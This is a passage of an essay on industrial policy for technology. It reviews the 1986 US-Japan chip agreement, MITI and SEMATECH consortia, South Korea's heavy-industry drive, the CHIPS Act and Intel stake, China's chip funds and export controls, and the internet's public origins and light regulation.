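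Texas Instruments and Micron did gain. DRAM reportedly provided up to 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew six-fold in two years. But the firms that had left the market didn't return. High prices instead encouraged South Korean companies, which the agreement didn't cover, to enter. According to Wikipedia's *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, Korea's share of the DRAM market rose from 5% in 1987 to 40% in 2001, while Japan's fell from 75% to 20%. The minimum prices can't explain all of this shift, since they ended in 1991 after American computer makers campaigned against them.

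The part of the agreement meant to open Japan's market did better. Foreign firms' share of that market reached 20.2% at the end of 1992, a year later than planned. Irwin credits both pressure from the Japanese ministry and American firms' greater efforts to sell in Japan. He thinks the agreement had little to do with the wider American recovery, which came from microprocessors and other specialised chips.

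The strongest defence of the minimum prices is that they may have saved Micron, which later became the only large American maker of DRAM. AI computers need a great deal of memory, so anyone who worries about relying on Asian suppliers might accept several years of expensive computers to keep an American one. But nobody planned this outcome in 1986, and Micron might have survived without the agreement. A direct subsidy would have helped Micron without enriching its Japanese rivals.

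### Did other countries harvest American research?

Kratsios's complaint that other countries profit from American discoveries rests partly on the examples of flat-panel displays and batteries. Most of the factories for both are abroad, but that doesn't show that protection would have kept them in America.

Engineers at the American electronics company RCA demonstrated liquid-crystal displays in 1968, and in the early 1970s a group at Westinghouse built an early version of the kind that laptops later used. Both companies lost interest before there was a large market. Japanese firms such as Sharp put simple displays into calculators and watches, and learned to make better ones. American firms gave up mainly because their managers didn't want to pay for years of improvement. A tariff would have done little to change that when so few people were buying displays.

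The government did try protection later, in 1991, when it put a duty of about 63% on advanced Japanese screens but not on finished laptops that contained them. Several computer makers moved laptop assembly abroad to avoid the duty. The government withdrew the duty in 1993. As in 1986, protecting a component harmed the larger American industry that used it.

Lithium batteries fit Kratsios's complaint better, although the discoveries weren't all American. Stanley Whittingham, a British chemist, built an early lithium battery at Exxon in the 1970s. John Goodenough, an American, found a better material at Oxford in 1980, and Akira Yoshino designed a safer battery in Japan. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991. But Goodenough's group in Texas later developed the cheaper iron phosphate material that Chinese firms now use in large numbers of electric cars.

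China helped its battery makers by subsidising electric cars and, for several years until 2019, giving the subsidies in practice only to cars with batteries from approved Chinese companies. This resembles what the Pentagon did for chips, except that the buyers were motorists rather than missile builders. The American government also supported batteries, granting $249 million in 2009 to A123 Systems, a company that grew out of research at MIT. But few Americans were buying electric cars yet, and A123 went bankrupt in 2012. A Chinese company bought most of it. China's battery makers had both protection and a large and growing number of buyers.

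Of Kratsios's cases, extreme ultraviolet lithography is the hardest to judge. Intel led the consortium behind the early American research, but the Dutch company ASML now makes all the machines. By the late 1990s American makers of lithography equipment had lost most of their market to Nikon and Canon of Japan. Intel wanted a supplier that could deliver, and the American government let ASML join the consortium on the condition that it did some of its work in the United States. In 2001 ASML bought the leading American lithography company, a sale the government could have blocked.

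ASML and its partners needed almost two more decades to turn the consortium's prototype into machines reliable enough for mass production. The German company Zeiss made the mirrors, and Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML later bought, developed the light source. If the government had kept ASML out, an American company might have done this work, but it is at least as likely that the machines would have arrived later or not at all. American chip designers have benefited greatly from the machines.

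### Chip tariffs and export controls

People who want an industrial policy for chips don't always want tariffs on them. ITIF's *Computer Chips vs. Potato Chips* (2022) called for lower chip tariffs around the world, subsidies to build factories in America, and an agreement with allies to limit sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China.

The Trump administration put a 25% tariff on a few kinds of advanced AI chip in January 2026, but exempted chips for American data centres. A month earlier, it had decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China if the government received 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so the government could collect its share by taxing them as they passed through the United States. The tariff works more like a tax on exports than protection for American factories. It also spares American computer users, who paid higher chip prices under the 1986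 agreement.

The export controls matter more. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, though it has changed the limits several times. The aim is to leave Chinese AI companies with less compute. But a ban on selling Nvidia's chips in China also protects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, from its strongest competitor. Huawei gets customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and the extra orders give it production experience that can lower its unit costs.

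Early evidence suggests the export controls slowed China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In June 2025 the American official in charge of the controls told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia was making. The quality of Chinese AI models is a less reliable measure of their effect, because the models' makers can learn to use fewer chips and can train on the outputs of American models.

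Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls have failed because they push China to develop substitutes. He has an interest in selling more chips, but the argument is reasonable. How much the controls added to China's efforts is unclear, because China set up a large national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls began. In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying an Nvidia chip that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell them. If China wants to protect Huawei anyway, selling China more Nvidia chips may do less to hold Huawei back than Huang suggests.

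Controls on chipmaking machines don't have the same drawback at first, because they limit what Huawei's suppliers can make as well as what Chinese companies can buy. They depend on ASML, the foreign company that Kratsios regrets. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers, some of them formerly at ASML, had built a prototype that had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Chipmakers elsewhere were using ASML's machines for mass production by 2019, so even meeting the official target would leave China about nine years behind.

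## How have targeted national technology programmes performed?

The Air Force bought chips for its missiles, not to found an industry. Programmes whose sponsors announced a technical or commercial goal in advance are a better test of whether governments can choose technologies well.

In the early 1980s many Americans thought Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) could pick industries and make them succeed. Wraight's *Rethinking the American Industrial Policy Debate* describes how leading Democrats took up proposals for an American equivalent, which would give subsidies and cheap loans to promising "sunrise" industries. Liberal economists such as Charles Schultze of the Brookings Institution attacked the idea, and the party dropped it. Wraight thinks the main reason was that it seemed incompatible with American political institutions. Thierer and Haaland add that most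 of the dire predictions that advocates of industrial policy made about American industry never came true.

### MITI's research consortia

MITI's best-known success was the VLSI project, named after very large-scale integration, which means packing huge numbers of transistors onto one chip. MITI feared that IBM would soon build computers from such chips, just as Japan was opening its computer market to foreign firms. From 1976 to 1980, it brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba to learn how to make the chips. The project cost roughly ¥70 billion, or about $300 million. The government lent the firms around 40% of this, which they had to repay only from any resulting profits.

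The five firms lent about 100 researchers to a joint laboratory to work on shared problems, such as printing finer patterns on chips. They did most of the other research in their own laboratories. The project led to about 1,000 patents and gave Nikon an early order for a chip-printing machine, a product in which it later beat its American rivals. The project probably helped Japanese firms take over the memory-chip market, because it solved manufacturing problems that every member faced. But the firms also spent heavily on their own research and could rely on demand from consumer electronics, so they might have caught up without the project, perhaps a little later.

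MITI did much worse in software. Cusumano's *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (1989) describes most of its joint software projects as embarrassing failures. The table lists the six that had finished when he wrote.

| Project | Years | Funding (¥ billion) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Software Company | 1966–72 | 2 | Failed to produce a common language for different makers' computers |
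| Program packages | 1970–78 | 10 | 70 programs, which attracted few users |
| Pattern recognition | 1971–80 | 22 | Machines that read postal addresses, and better graphics displays |
| Software modules | 1973–76 | 3 | Little that customers wanted |
| Software production technology | 1976–81 | 7.5 | About 20 tools, many of them soon out of date |
| Software maintenance | 1981–86 | 5 | 10 sets of tools, none good enough to spread widely |

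The production technology project had a reasonable plan that went wrong. Its members wrote tools for a programming language called PL/I, partly because it favoured neither business nor engineering users. They designed the tools for batch processing, in which a programmer submits a whole program and waits for the results. The company teams kept to this plan even though PL/I never became popular and programmers were already moving to terminals where they could correct a program as they went along.

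Only the pattern recognition project had a clearly useful result. An American who looked only at the VLSI project would have thought very highly of MITI's judgement. In *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (1996), Richard Beason and David Weinstein compared whole industries from 1955 to 1990 and found that those with more government support did not grow faster. This does not support the idea that MITI made Japan rich by choosing winners. The comparison may be unfair to MITI's high-technology projects, however, because much of the support went to declining industries, which governments often help for political reasons.

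### The Fifth Generation

In 1982 MITI started a much more ambitious project, the Fifth Generation, to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. A programmer would state facts and rules, such as "all parents are older than their children", and the computer would work out what followed. Because this takes many steps, the project designed machines with hundreds of processors working at once. It built five models, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

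Japan's Fifth Generation project built working machines, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Evan Tick, an American computer scientist who had worked at the project's institute, explained why in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992). The project had tried to outperform ordinary microprocessors with a special design, but ordinary microprocessors were getting faster every year. Companies could also adopt a faster ordinary chip without changing how they wrote programs, whereas the new machines needed a new kind of programming.

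Tick thought the main benefit was a generation of well-trained computer scientists. The institute brought together engineers from rival companies, put them in touch with foreign researchers and produced an unusually large number of PhDs. A New York Times report that Watkins reproduces says the project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. Ishikawa counts only around 100 young engineers on the project, so the larger figure must include people at the companies and universities that worked with it. Tokyo Weekender also lists 382 patents and 100 free software packages. But Tick wondered whether the country needed such a large project to get these benefits. He suggested a permanent research institute, which could train people without having to produce advanced products by a deadline.

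Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the project as basic research for the benefit of the whole world, which never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. If so, its poor sales are the wrong measure of its success. But basic research doesn't usually need five models of a large computer, and MITI chose one approach to computing before anybody knew whether it was the best. Today's AI does run on highly parallel machines, but it learns from examples instead of depending on rules that people write.

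### American and British replies

The Fifth Generation project alarmed other governments. Treleaven argues in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that its main effect abroad was to change how those governments organised computing research. Before the project, companies and universities in Europe had little contact with each other.

DARPA's reply was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. DARPA promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. It planned to improve chips, parallel computers and AI programs at the same time and then combine them. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that the parts were never combined as planned. The vehicle could follow a road slowly in good conditions, but DARPA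 stopped work on it in the late 1980s, when it was still far from meeting the Army's needs.

The initiative helped pay for better speech recognition and new parallel computers. It also contributed to ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that learned from examples to steer a vehicle in the late 1980s. Learning from examples is much closer to modern AI than the hand-written rules from which DARPA had expected the most. DARPA's officials chose the wrong main approach, but they funded enough different people to support a better one as well.

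Britain's Alvey programme ran from 1983 to 1988 and cost about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million. It supported joint research by companies and universities on chips, software, AI and the way people use computers. The official evaluation, which Ken Guy, Luke Georghiou and colleagues published in 1991, found that it had achieved many of its technical goals and built a stronger research community but had not made Britain's IT industry more competitive. Alvey paid only for research at a stage where rivals were willing to share it. Companies were supposed to turn the results into products, but many didn't have the money or the customers to do so. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the Japanese firms that Alvey was meant to help Britain compete with, bought 80% of ICL, the leading British computer maker.

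### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip companies formed SEMATECH in 1987 to improve their manufacturing. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid nearly half. The members paid the rest, each contributing 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. More than half of the 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies.

At first, SEMATECH bought and tested manufacturing equipment for all its members. It soon began giving more of its money to equipment makers to help them design better machines. In 1991 it spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with these companies, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Three members left in 1992 and 1993 and complained about the change. Smaller firms also objected to the membership fees. A $1 million fee was a lot for a company with sales of $20 million,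 while the cap on fees helped the largest companies.

American chipmakers recovered in the following years, and many people gave SEMATECH some of the credit. Intel thought better production had saved it $200 million to $300 million, in return for contributions of about $17 million a year. But *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) points out that the dollar had fallen, the 1986 agreement with Japan had raised chip prices, and the market was moving from memory chips to the microprocessors that American firms made best.

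Irwin and Klenow ask a narrower question, which is how membership changed the companies' own research spending. They distinguish two reasons for joining:

- *Commitment.* Each firm does too little of the research that also helps its rivals. If all the firms promise to pay for more of it, total research spending should rise.
- *Sharing.* The firms are all doing the same research separately. If they do it once, together, total spending should fall.

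Suppose 14 companies each spend $10 million a year testing the same machines. If SEMATECH tests the machines once for $20 million, total spending falls from $140 million to $20 million, and the companies learn just as much. They would have good reason to do this without a subsidy. The case for public money is stronger if the purpose is to commit firms to research that benefits them all, because each firm would prefer to let the others pay for it.

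Irwin and Klenow used data on 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members, and estimated an equation of the form

R&D/sales = a × membership + b × last year's R&D/sales + controls + error,

where the controls allow for permanent differences between firms, the state of the industry each year, and each firm's age. Membership appeared to lower research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales. The members in the sample sold $20.7 billion of products in 1991, so a fall of 1.4% of sales comes to about $300 million a year. Irwin and Klenow conclude that SEMATECH mostly helped its members avoid duplicating research. They found no clear effect on productivity, because it varied too much from year to year.

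The $300 million figure is much less reliable than it looks. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found that two sets of results were swapped in the published table, which also contained other errors. One estimate of the effect on research as a share of sales, printed as −1.04 percentage points, should have been about −0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips or other semiconductor devices. When Flamm and Wang corrected these problems and added more companies and years, most estimates still pointed to lower spending, but they varied a good deal with the choice of companies and method.

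They also question what lower spending would prove. Sharing can increase research spending by making further projects worthwhile. Suppose two firms each need to do the same preliminary research at a cost of 60, then spend 30 on a product that will earn 80. Alone, each would spend 90 to earn 80, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 60 to earn 80, and total research spending rises from nothing to 120. This is another coordination failure, so a subsidy could help start the arrangement.

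Flamm and Wang think the strongest evidence for SEMATECH's value came when federal funding ended in fiscal 1996. Its members kept paying, and contributed more than before. That shows they found it useful, but suggests they could have paid for it themselves, at least once it was running. SEMATECH then began admitting foreign companies, which would have been hard to justify while American taxpayers were paying to help American firms beat them.

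### Commercial projects and Congress

The six American programmes that Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991) had a worse record. All were large federal attempts to develop commercial technology: the supersonic airliner that Congress cancelled in 1971, the Space Shuttle, communications satellites, a nuclear breeder reactor, synthetic fuels from coal, and solar cells. Cohen and Noll judge the satellites a clear success and the solar cells a partial one. The other four cost far more than they were worth.

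The Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee was supposed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. Its estimated cost rose several-fold, while cheaper uranium and slower growth in electricity demand removed most of the reason for building it. Congress cancelled the reactor in 1983, after the government had spent about $1.7 billion. In 1980, Congress had also set up a corporation to support synthetic fuel production, with an initial $20 billion and a goal of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Oil prices then fell, which made synthetic fuel far too expensive, and Congress closed the corporation after it had supported only a handful of plants.

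Private investors also misjudged oil prices. Cohen and Noll's more important finding is that politicians are least willing to cancel a failing project at the stage when stopping would save the most money. A small research programme employs few people, so few members of Congress will defend it, but once construction begins, contractors in many districts depend on the project. Politicians also want visible results before the next election, which encourages them to build a full-size plant before anyone has tested cheaper alternatives. The successful satellite programme had less political protection, and the government ended it in the 1970s.

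Six programmes are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and Cohen and Noll chose large projects, which attract the most political interest. But their explanation fits other cases, and it supports the fear in the 1980s that an American MITI would come to serve Congress. It also suggests that a government should test several designs on a small scale and, before local jobs depend on a project, decide how to stop it.

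### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

The strongest modern evidence for targeting comes from South Korea. In 1969 President Nixon said America's Asian allies would have to do more to defend themselves. South Korea had almost no arms industry, so in 1973 its ruler, Park Chung-hee, began a drive to build up steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Foreign lenders had doubted such plans. The World Bank had helped block a steel mill in 1969 because it thought Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel".

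The government mainly used cheap credit. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, reports that subsidised loans for government purposes made up about half of all domestic lending, at interest rates about five percentage points below normal. The chosen industries also received tax breaks and could import materials duty-free. After Park's assassination in 1979, his successors dismantled most of the programme, so Lane can see what happened both during and after it.

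Lane compares the targeted industries with other Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986, measuring changes relative to 1972. Output grew over 100% more in the targeted industries than in the others, and output per worker ended up more than 15% higher. The targeted industries also became more likely to succeed in world markets, but much of this advantage appeared only in the 1980s, after the drive had ended, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed much of it. Industries that bought steel, chemicals and other materials from the targeted ones grew too.

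The comparison would be misleading if the government had helped some industries by diverting investment from the rest. Lane finds no sign that investment in the other industries fell, but those industries might have invested more if the cheap loans had been open to everyone. Lane also says that his study doesn't measure the programme's cost or its effect on the whole economy.

Kim, Lee and Shin (2021) report less encouraging results from individual factories in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*. They agree that the targeted industries grew quickly, but find that total factor productivity in those industries grew no faster than elsewhere, because capital and workers went increasingly to the wrong factories, especially new ones. If the government gives a well-run steel mill and a badly run one the same cheap loan, both buy machines and output per worker rises at both, but the country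 would have produced more by giving all the money to the better mill. Lane's results and those of Kim and colleagues could therefore both be right about what each measured.

Two other economists, Jaedo Choi and Andrei Levchenko, studied firms that received cheap foreign loans. Between 1982 and 2009, a firm with an average subsidy had annual sales growth 8.6% higher than a similar firm without one, according to NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy*. Washington Examiner's *Did industrial policy really boost the South Korean economy?* quotes their estimate that Korean welfare would have been 22 to 31% lower without the policy. That range comes from a model and depends on how long firms keep what they learn from experience. The article also notes that the government already controlled access to foreign loans under a 1966 law, so some of the gain may have come from the government easing its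 own restriction.

The drive probably changed what Korea could make. But Korea was catching up, and its planners borrowed parts of their programme from an earlier Japanese plan. They knew that steel mills and shipyards worked and that people would buy the products. The Fifth Generation's planners had the much harder task of guessing what a successful computer would look like in ten years.

### The CHIPS Act and the Intel shares

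American policy has moved closer to Korea's since 2022. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion to support chip factories and $11 billion for research, along with a tax credit that Congress later raised from 25% to 35% of the cost of a factory. The Commerce Department promised to pay most of the grants in instalments as companies built the factories and started production.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has been producing them in Arizona since late 2024. The government promised it up to $6.6 billion under the CHIPS Act. This is a success for a programme meant to bring advanced chip factories to the United States, but TSMC had announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, two years before the Act. It already expected some government support at the time, so nobody knows how much it would have built without the grant.

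Intel has been more difficult. In November 2024 the government promised it up to $7.9 billion. Intel received $2.2 billion of that, but it was losing money and postponed its new Ohio factories until at least 2030. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take shares in return for the rest of the grant and $3.2 billion from a military chip programme. The government got 433 million shares at $20.47 each, or about 10% of the company.

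At the end of 2025 those shares were worth about $16 billion, a large paper profit. Holding shares is close to what Mazzucato recommends, since the public gains if the company it supported recovers. But the share price also depends on how investors feel about AI, so it is a poor measure of whether Intel can make chips that other companies want to buy.

In the new agreement, the government also gave up some of the original programme's safeguards. It paid Intel the remaining money early and dropped the construction and production milestones. It kept the right to buy another 5% of Intel cheaply if the company gives up majority ownership of its factories, which discourages Intel from selling them but doesn't require it to finish one. As a large shareholder, the government now also has a financial reason to favour Intel over its competitors and to rescue it again. This may make support harder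 to end than in the programmes Cohen and Noll studied, where politicians found it hard to stop projects with contractors in their districts even though the government had no stake in those contractors.

The administration has since applied the idea to smaller firms. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to put up to $150 million of CHIPS money into xLight, a start-up developing a new light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography, in exchange for a stake. This is a better place for the government to accept a high risk, because the sum is small and private investors may be unwilling to wait for results.

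### China's funds and DeepSeek

China has tried targeting on a much larger scale. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or nearly $100 billion in total. Local governments also run *guidance funds*, which use public money to attract private investors into favoured industries. By the end of 2022, about 2,100 government guidance funds had raised only about half of their combined target of nearly 13 trillion yuan.

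Some of the chip money produced strong companies, including makers of memory chips that now compete with foreign firms, but much of it was wasted. A company in Wuhan that promised a factory worth over 100 billion yuan collapsed without making a chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, a leading state-backed chip group, defaulted on its debts in 2020. The authorities later investigated several of the national fund's managers for corruption. China had aimed to make 70% of the chips it used by 2025, but most estimates put the actual share well under half. In January 2025 the central government told local governments to stop creating funds merely to lure companies from other places, a practice that moves factories around without adding to the country's total.

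The Chinese government has had a national AI plan since 2017, which aims to make China the world leader by 2030. It named a "national team" of companies to build shared platforms, with Baidu responsible for driverless cars, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Some public support worked. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023) that Chinese facial recognition firms whose police contracts gave them access to large amounts of data went on to develop more commercial software than firms whose contracts gave them less. The authorities used much of this technology to watch their own citizens, so its effects were not only commercial.

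DeepSeek, whose models drew the world's attention in early 2025, was not on the national team. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before American export controls began. Its success counts against the belief that planners know which companies will lead. The state did contribute more generally, by educating researchers. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers they could trace had trained and worked only in China, mostly at public universities.

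DeepSeek now also depends on an industry that the government chose. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but that technical problems had forced it to use Nvidia's for training and Huawei's only for running the model. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), DeepSeek says that Huawei's newer chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Running a finished model is easier than training one, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without a serious fault. Even so, Huawei now has a demanding customer that can report problems, much as the first chipmakers did when they supplied American missile builders.

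China's computing power for AI is still modest. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% as much computing capacity as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. Horinger is one of the largest in China. The constraint is chips rather than electricity. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and they use more power for the same work. A comparison of two sites can't measure the gap between two countries, and export controls explain some of the difference. But twelve years and nearly $100 billion of chip funding have evidently not removed China's main shortage in AI.

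### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union is trying to buy computing power directly. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips for training very large models. Officials expected private investors to supply about two thirds of the money. By that summer, companies and governments had sent in 76 proposals for sites in 16 countries.

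Large data centres are known to be useful for AI, so the plan avoids the Fifth Generation's mistake. It is less clear who will use them. Europe has few companies that train frontier models, and a company with enough customers can usually rent chips from a commercial cloud provider. If high electricity prices, scarce investment or slow permits are the main obstacles for European AI companies, more public chips will help only a little. The private share of the funding is a useful test of demand, because investors will want to know who will pay for the computing time. The test works only if investors stand to lose their money when customers don't come, so guarantees from national governments would weaken it.

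Europe's earlier plan for chips gives some reason for caution. The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of world production to 20% by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors called this very unlikely and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7%. Germany had promised about €10 billion towards an Intel factory in Magdeburg, which Intel cancelled in July 2025. Germany had not yet paid the subsidy, so the failure cost taxpayers far less than it might have.

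The gigafactory plan also has to satisfy many governments. Five sites can't go to all 16 countries, and a member state that gets nothing may demand something else in return. Cohen and Noll would expect this to influence where the chips go, and perhaps how many sites there are. Spreading the same number of chips over more sites would make each one less useful for training a single large model.

### Competition, performance tests and end dates

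People who favour industrial policy often recommend that governments make recipients compete, test their performance, and set an end date for the support. Each recommendation has some evidence behind it, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Competition has the broadest evidence behind it. In *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), Philippe Aghion and colleagues used data on large numbers of Chinese factories from 1998 to 2007 to show that subsidies and tax breaks did more for productivity in industries with more competition, and when officials spread them across many firms instead of giving them to a few. This fits the VLSI project, whose members shared research and then competed for customers.

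Firms that compete with each other can make poor research partners. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied a large number of Japanese government-sponsored consortia, measuring how many patents members obtained in the fields they were working on. Consortia did best when they worked on basic research, and somewhat worse when their members sold competing products, presumably because the members were afraid to share what they knew. So a government should want firms to compete for sales, but a joint project will go better if it keeps to problems that give no member an advantage over the others.

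Korea is again the best-known example of performance tests, since its government had rewarded exporters from the 1960s. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) argues that Korean subsidies worked because officials demanded results in return, especially exports. Exports are a good test because foreign buyers have no reason to please the Korean government, whereas a tariff would make a domestic sales target easier to meet. However, nobody has separated the effect of the export tests from that of the cheap loans, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a lot of money went to the wrong factories despite the tests.

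End dates are the weakest predictor of success. The Fifth Generation, Alvey and most of MITI's failed software projects all had them. Korea's drive ended suddenly because the president was assassinated. An end date is still useful because it limits the loss and shows whether the recipients value a programme enough to pay for it themselves, as SEMATECH's members did. The government should announce the date at the start, before anyone has built a factory that depends on the money.

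The way people choose cases weakens all these lessons. Suppose governments run 40 programmes, 30 of them with end dates, and one in five succeeds whether or not it has an end date. Eight programmes succeed, six of them with end dates. Someone who studies only the successes will see that three quarters had an end date and may recommend one to everybody, even though three quarters of the failures had one too. This mistake is easy to make because historians write far more about the VLSI project than about Japan's software modules.

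Cusumano's list and the studies by Aghion and by Branstetter and Sakakibara are less exposed to it, because they include ordinary programmes and failures. That is a good reason to trust the lesson about competition more than the other two. Even so, governments didn't hand out the subsidies at random, and officials in competitive industries may have been more capable in other ways.

Capable officials probably also make performance tests work. Lane thinks successful industrial policy depends on a competent bureaucracy and politicians with the right incentives. Park was a dictator who feared an invasion and could cut off a company's credit. The Commerce Department wrote sensible milestones into Intel's grant but removed them nine months later, when Intel was in trouble.

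## Does light regulation explain American leadership in digital technology?

The internet is a better example for people who distrust deals like Intel's. No official chose Amazon or Google, and the United States regulated online business lightly while both were growing. But both companies grew on a network that came out of decades of public spending, so people who favour industrial policy also cite the internet as evidence.

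### A public network

ARPA paid for ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, so that its researchers could share expensive machines. The network connected its first four computers in 1969. It used *packet switching*, which cuts a message into small pieces, sends each piece separately and reassembles them at the other end. This lets many people share a line that a single telephone call would keep busy. Janet Abbate (1999) describes in *Inventing the Internet* how ARPA offered the network to AT&T in the early 1970s, and AT&T turned it down.

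Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn then worked out common rules, now called TCP/IP, that let separate networks exchange packets. ARPA paid programmers to build these rules into a version of the Unix operating system that many universities used, and switched its own network to TCP/IP in 1983. Anyone could use TCP/IP without buying a licence or asking its designers for permission.

In 1986 the National Science Foundation started NSFNET to connect universities to its supercomputer centres. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997) puts the programme's cost at $200 million by 1995. Over that time the speed of the main long-distance lines, or *backbone*, rose from 56,000 to 45 million bits per second. The foundation allowed only research and education traffic on the backbone, so a company that wanted to carry business messages between cities had to build or rent its own lines.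 It also encouraged the regional networks that linked universities to the backbone to find commercial customers. In April 1995 it shut the backbone down and gave the regional networks money to buy service from private carriers.

This is a good example of crowding in, and the government withdrew at the right time. It is less clear what would have happened without public money. Americans could already go online through private services such as CompuServe and AOL, and by the early 1990s millions of French homes had a Minitel terminal from the state telephone company. The owner of each service decided what customers could reach. Without public money, people would probably still have gone online in the 1990s, but perhaps through a few companies that could charge or refuse anyone with a new idea.

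Europe's governments made a large contribution too. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a physics laboratory that they fund, and CERN gave it away in 1993. That year a team at an NSF-supported centre in Illinois released Mosaic, the first popular web browser, and several of its programmers left to help start Netscape. Europe produced the central invention but few of the companies, so public research can't fully explain America's lead.

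### Few rules for online business

In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission decided not to regulate data services as it regulated telephone calls. It also made AT&T offer its lines to data companies on equal terms. Most Americans paid a flat monthly fee for local calls, so they could stay online for hours, while most Europeans paid by the minute. Internet companies' freedom therefore depended partly on strict rules for telephone companies, much as chipmakers' freedom to use the transistor had depended on the AT&T decree.

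The best-known example of light regulation is Section 230 of a 1996 law. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy was legally responsible for a user's post, partly because it removed some offensive messages. A company that moderated its site was therefore in more legal danger than one that didn't. Under Section 230, a website is not treated as the publisher of what its users write, and it can remove posts without losing this protection. The protection doesn't cover copyright or federal crimes. Checking ten million posts a day for one minute each would take more than 20,000 people working eight-hour days, so it is hard to see how large social networks could have run without some protection of this kind.

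The Clinton administration's 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* said the private sector should lead and any necessary law should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". The next year Congress banned new taxes on internet access. A 1992 Supreme Court decision already let sellers avoid collecting sales tax in states where they had no premises. *In a World Without Borders* (Goolsbee 2000) estimates from survey data on internet users that charging the ordinary sales tax would have cut the number of online buyers by up to 24%. But a tax advantage for online shops over physical ones is closer to industrial policy than to light regulation.

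Liability rules can also affect investment. In 2008 an appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision could store customers' recordings on its own machines without breaking copyright law. Josh Lerner (2011) compared American and European venture capital before and after the ruling in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies*. He estimated that the ruling brought American firms an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. A technology trade association supported the study, and cloud computing was growing quickly in America anyway, but the ruling plausibly had some effect.

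The United States had both a publicly built network and light regulation before the boom, so their effects can't be separated using American history alone. Mazzucato can argue that the companies needed the network, and Thierer can argue that permissionless innovation turned a research tool into an industry. Both are probably right. A comparison with Europe comes closest to testing Thierer's claim.

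### Europe's missing companies

Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in 2025 that the European Union was "late to the race" in AI because its digital rules had held back progress, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* In The Washington Times, Stephen Moore writes that America's "Magnificent Seven" technology companies are worth more than all European companies combined. That shows how large the gap is, but the internet laws can't explain how all seven began, because Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and Amazon existed before Section 230, and the first two date from the 1970s.

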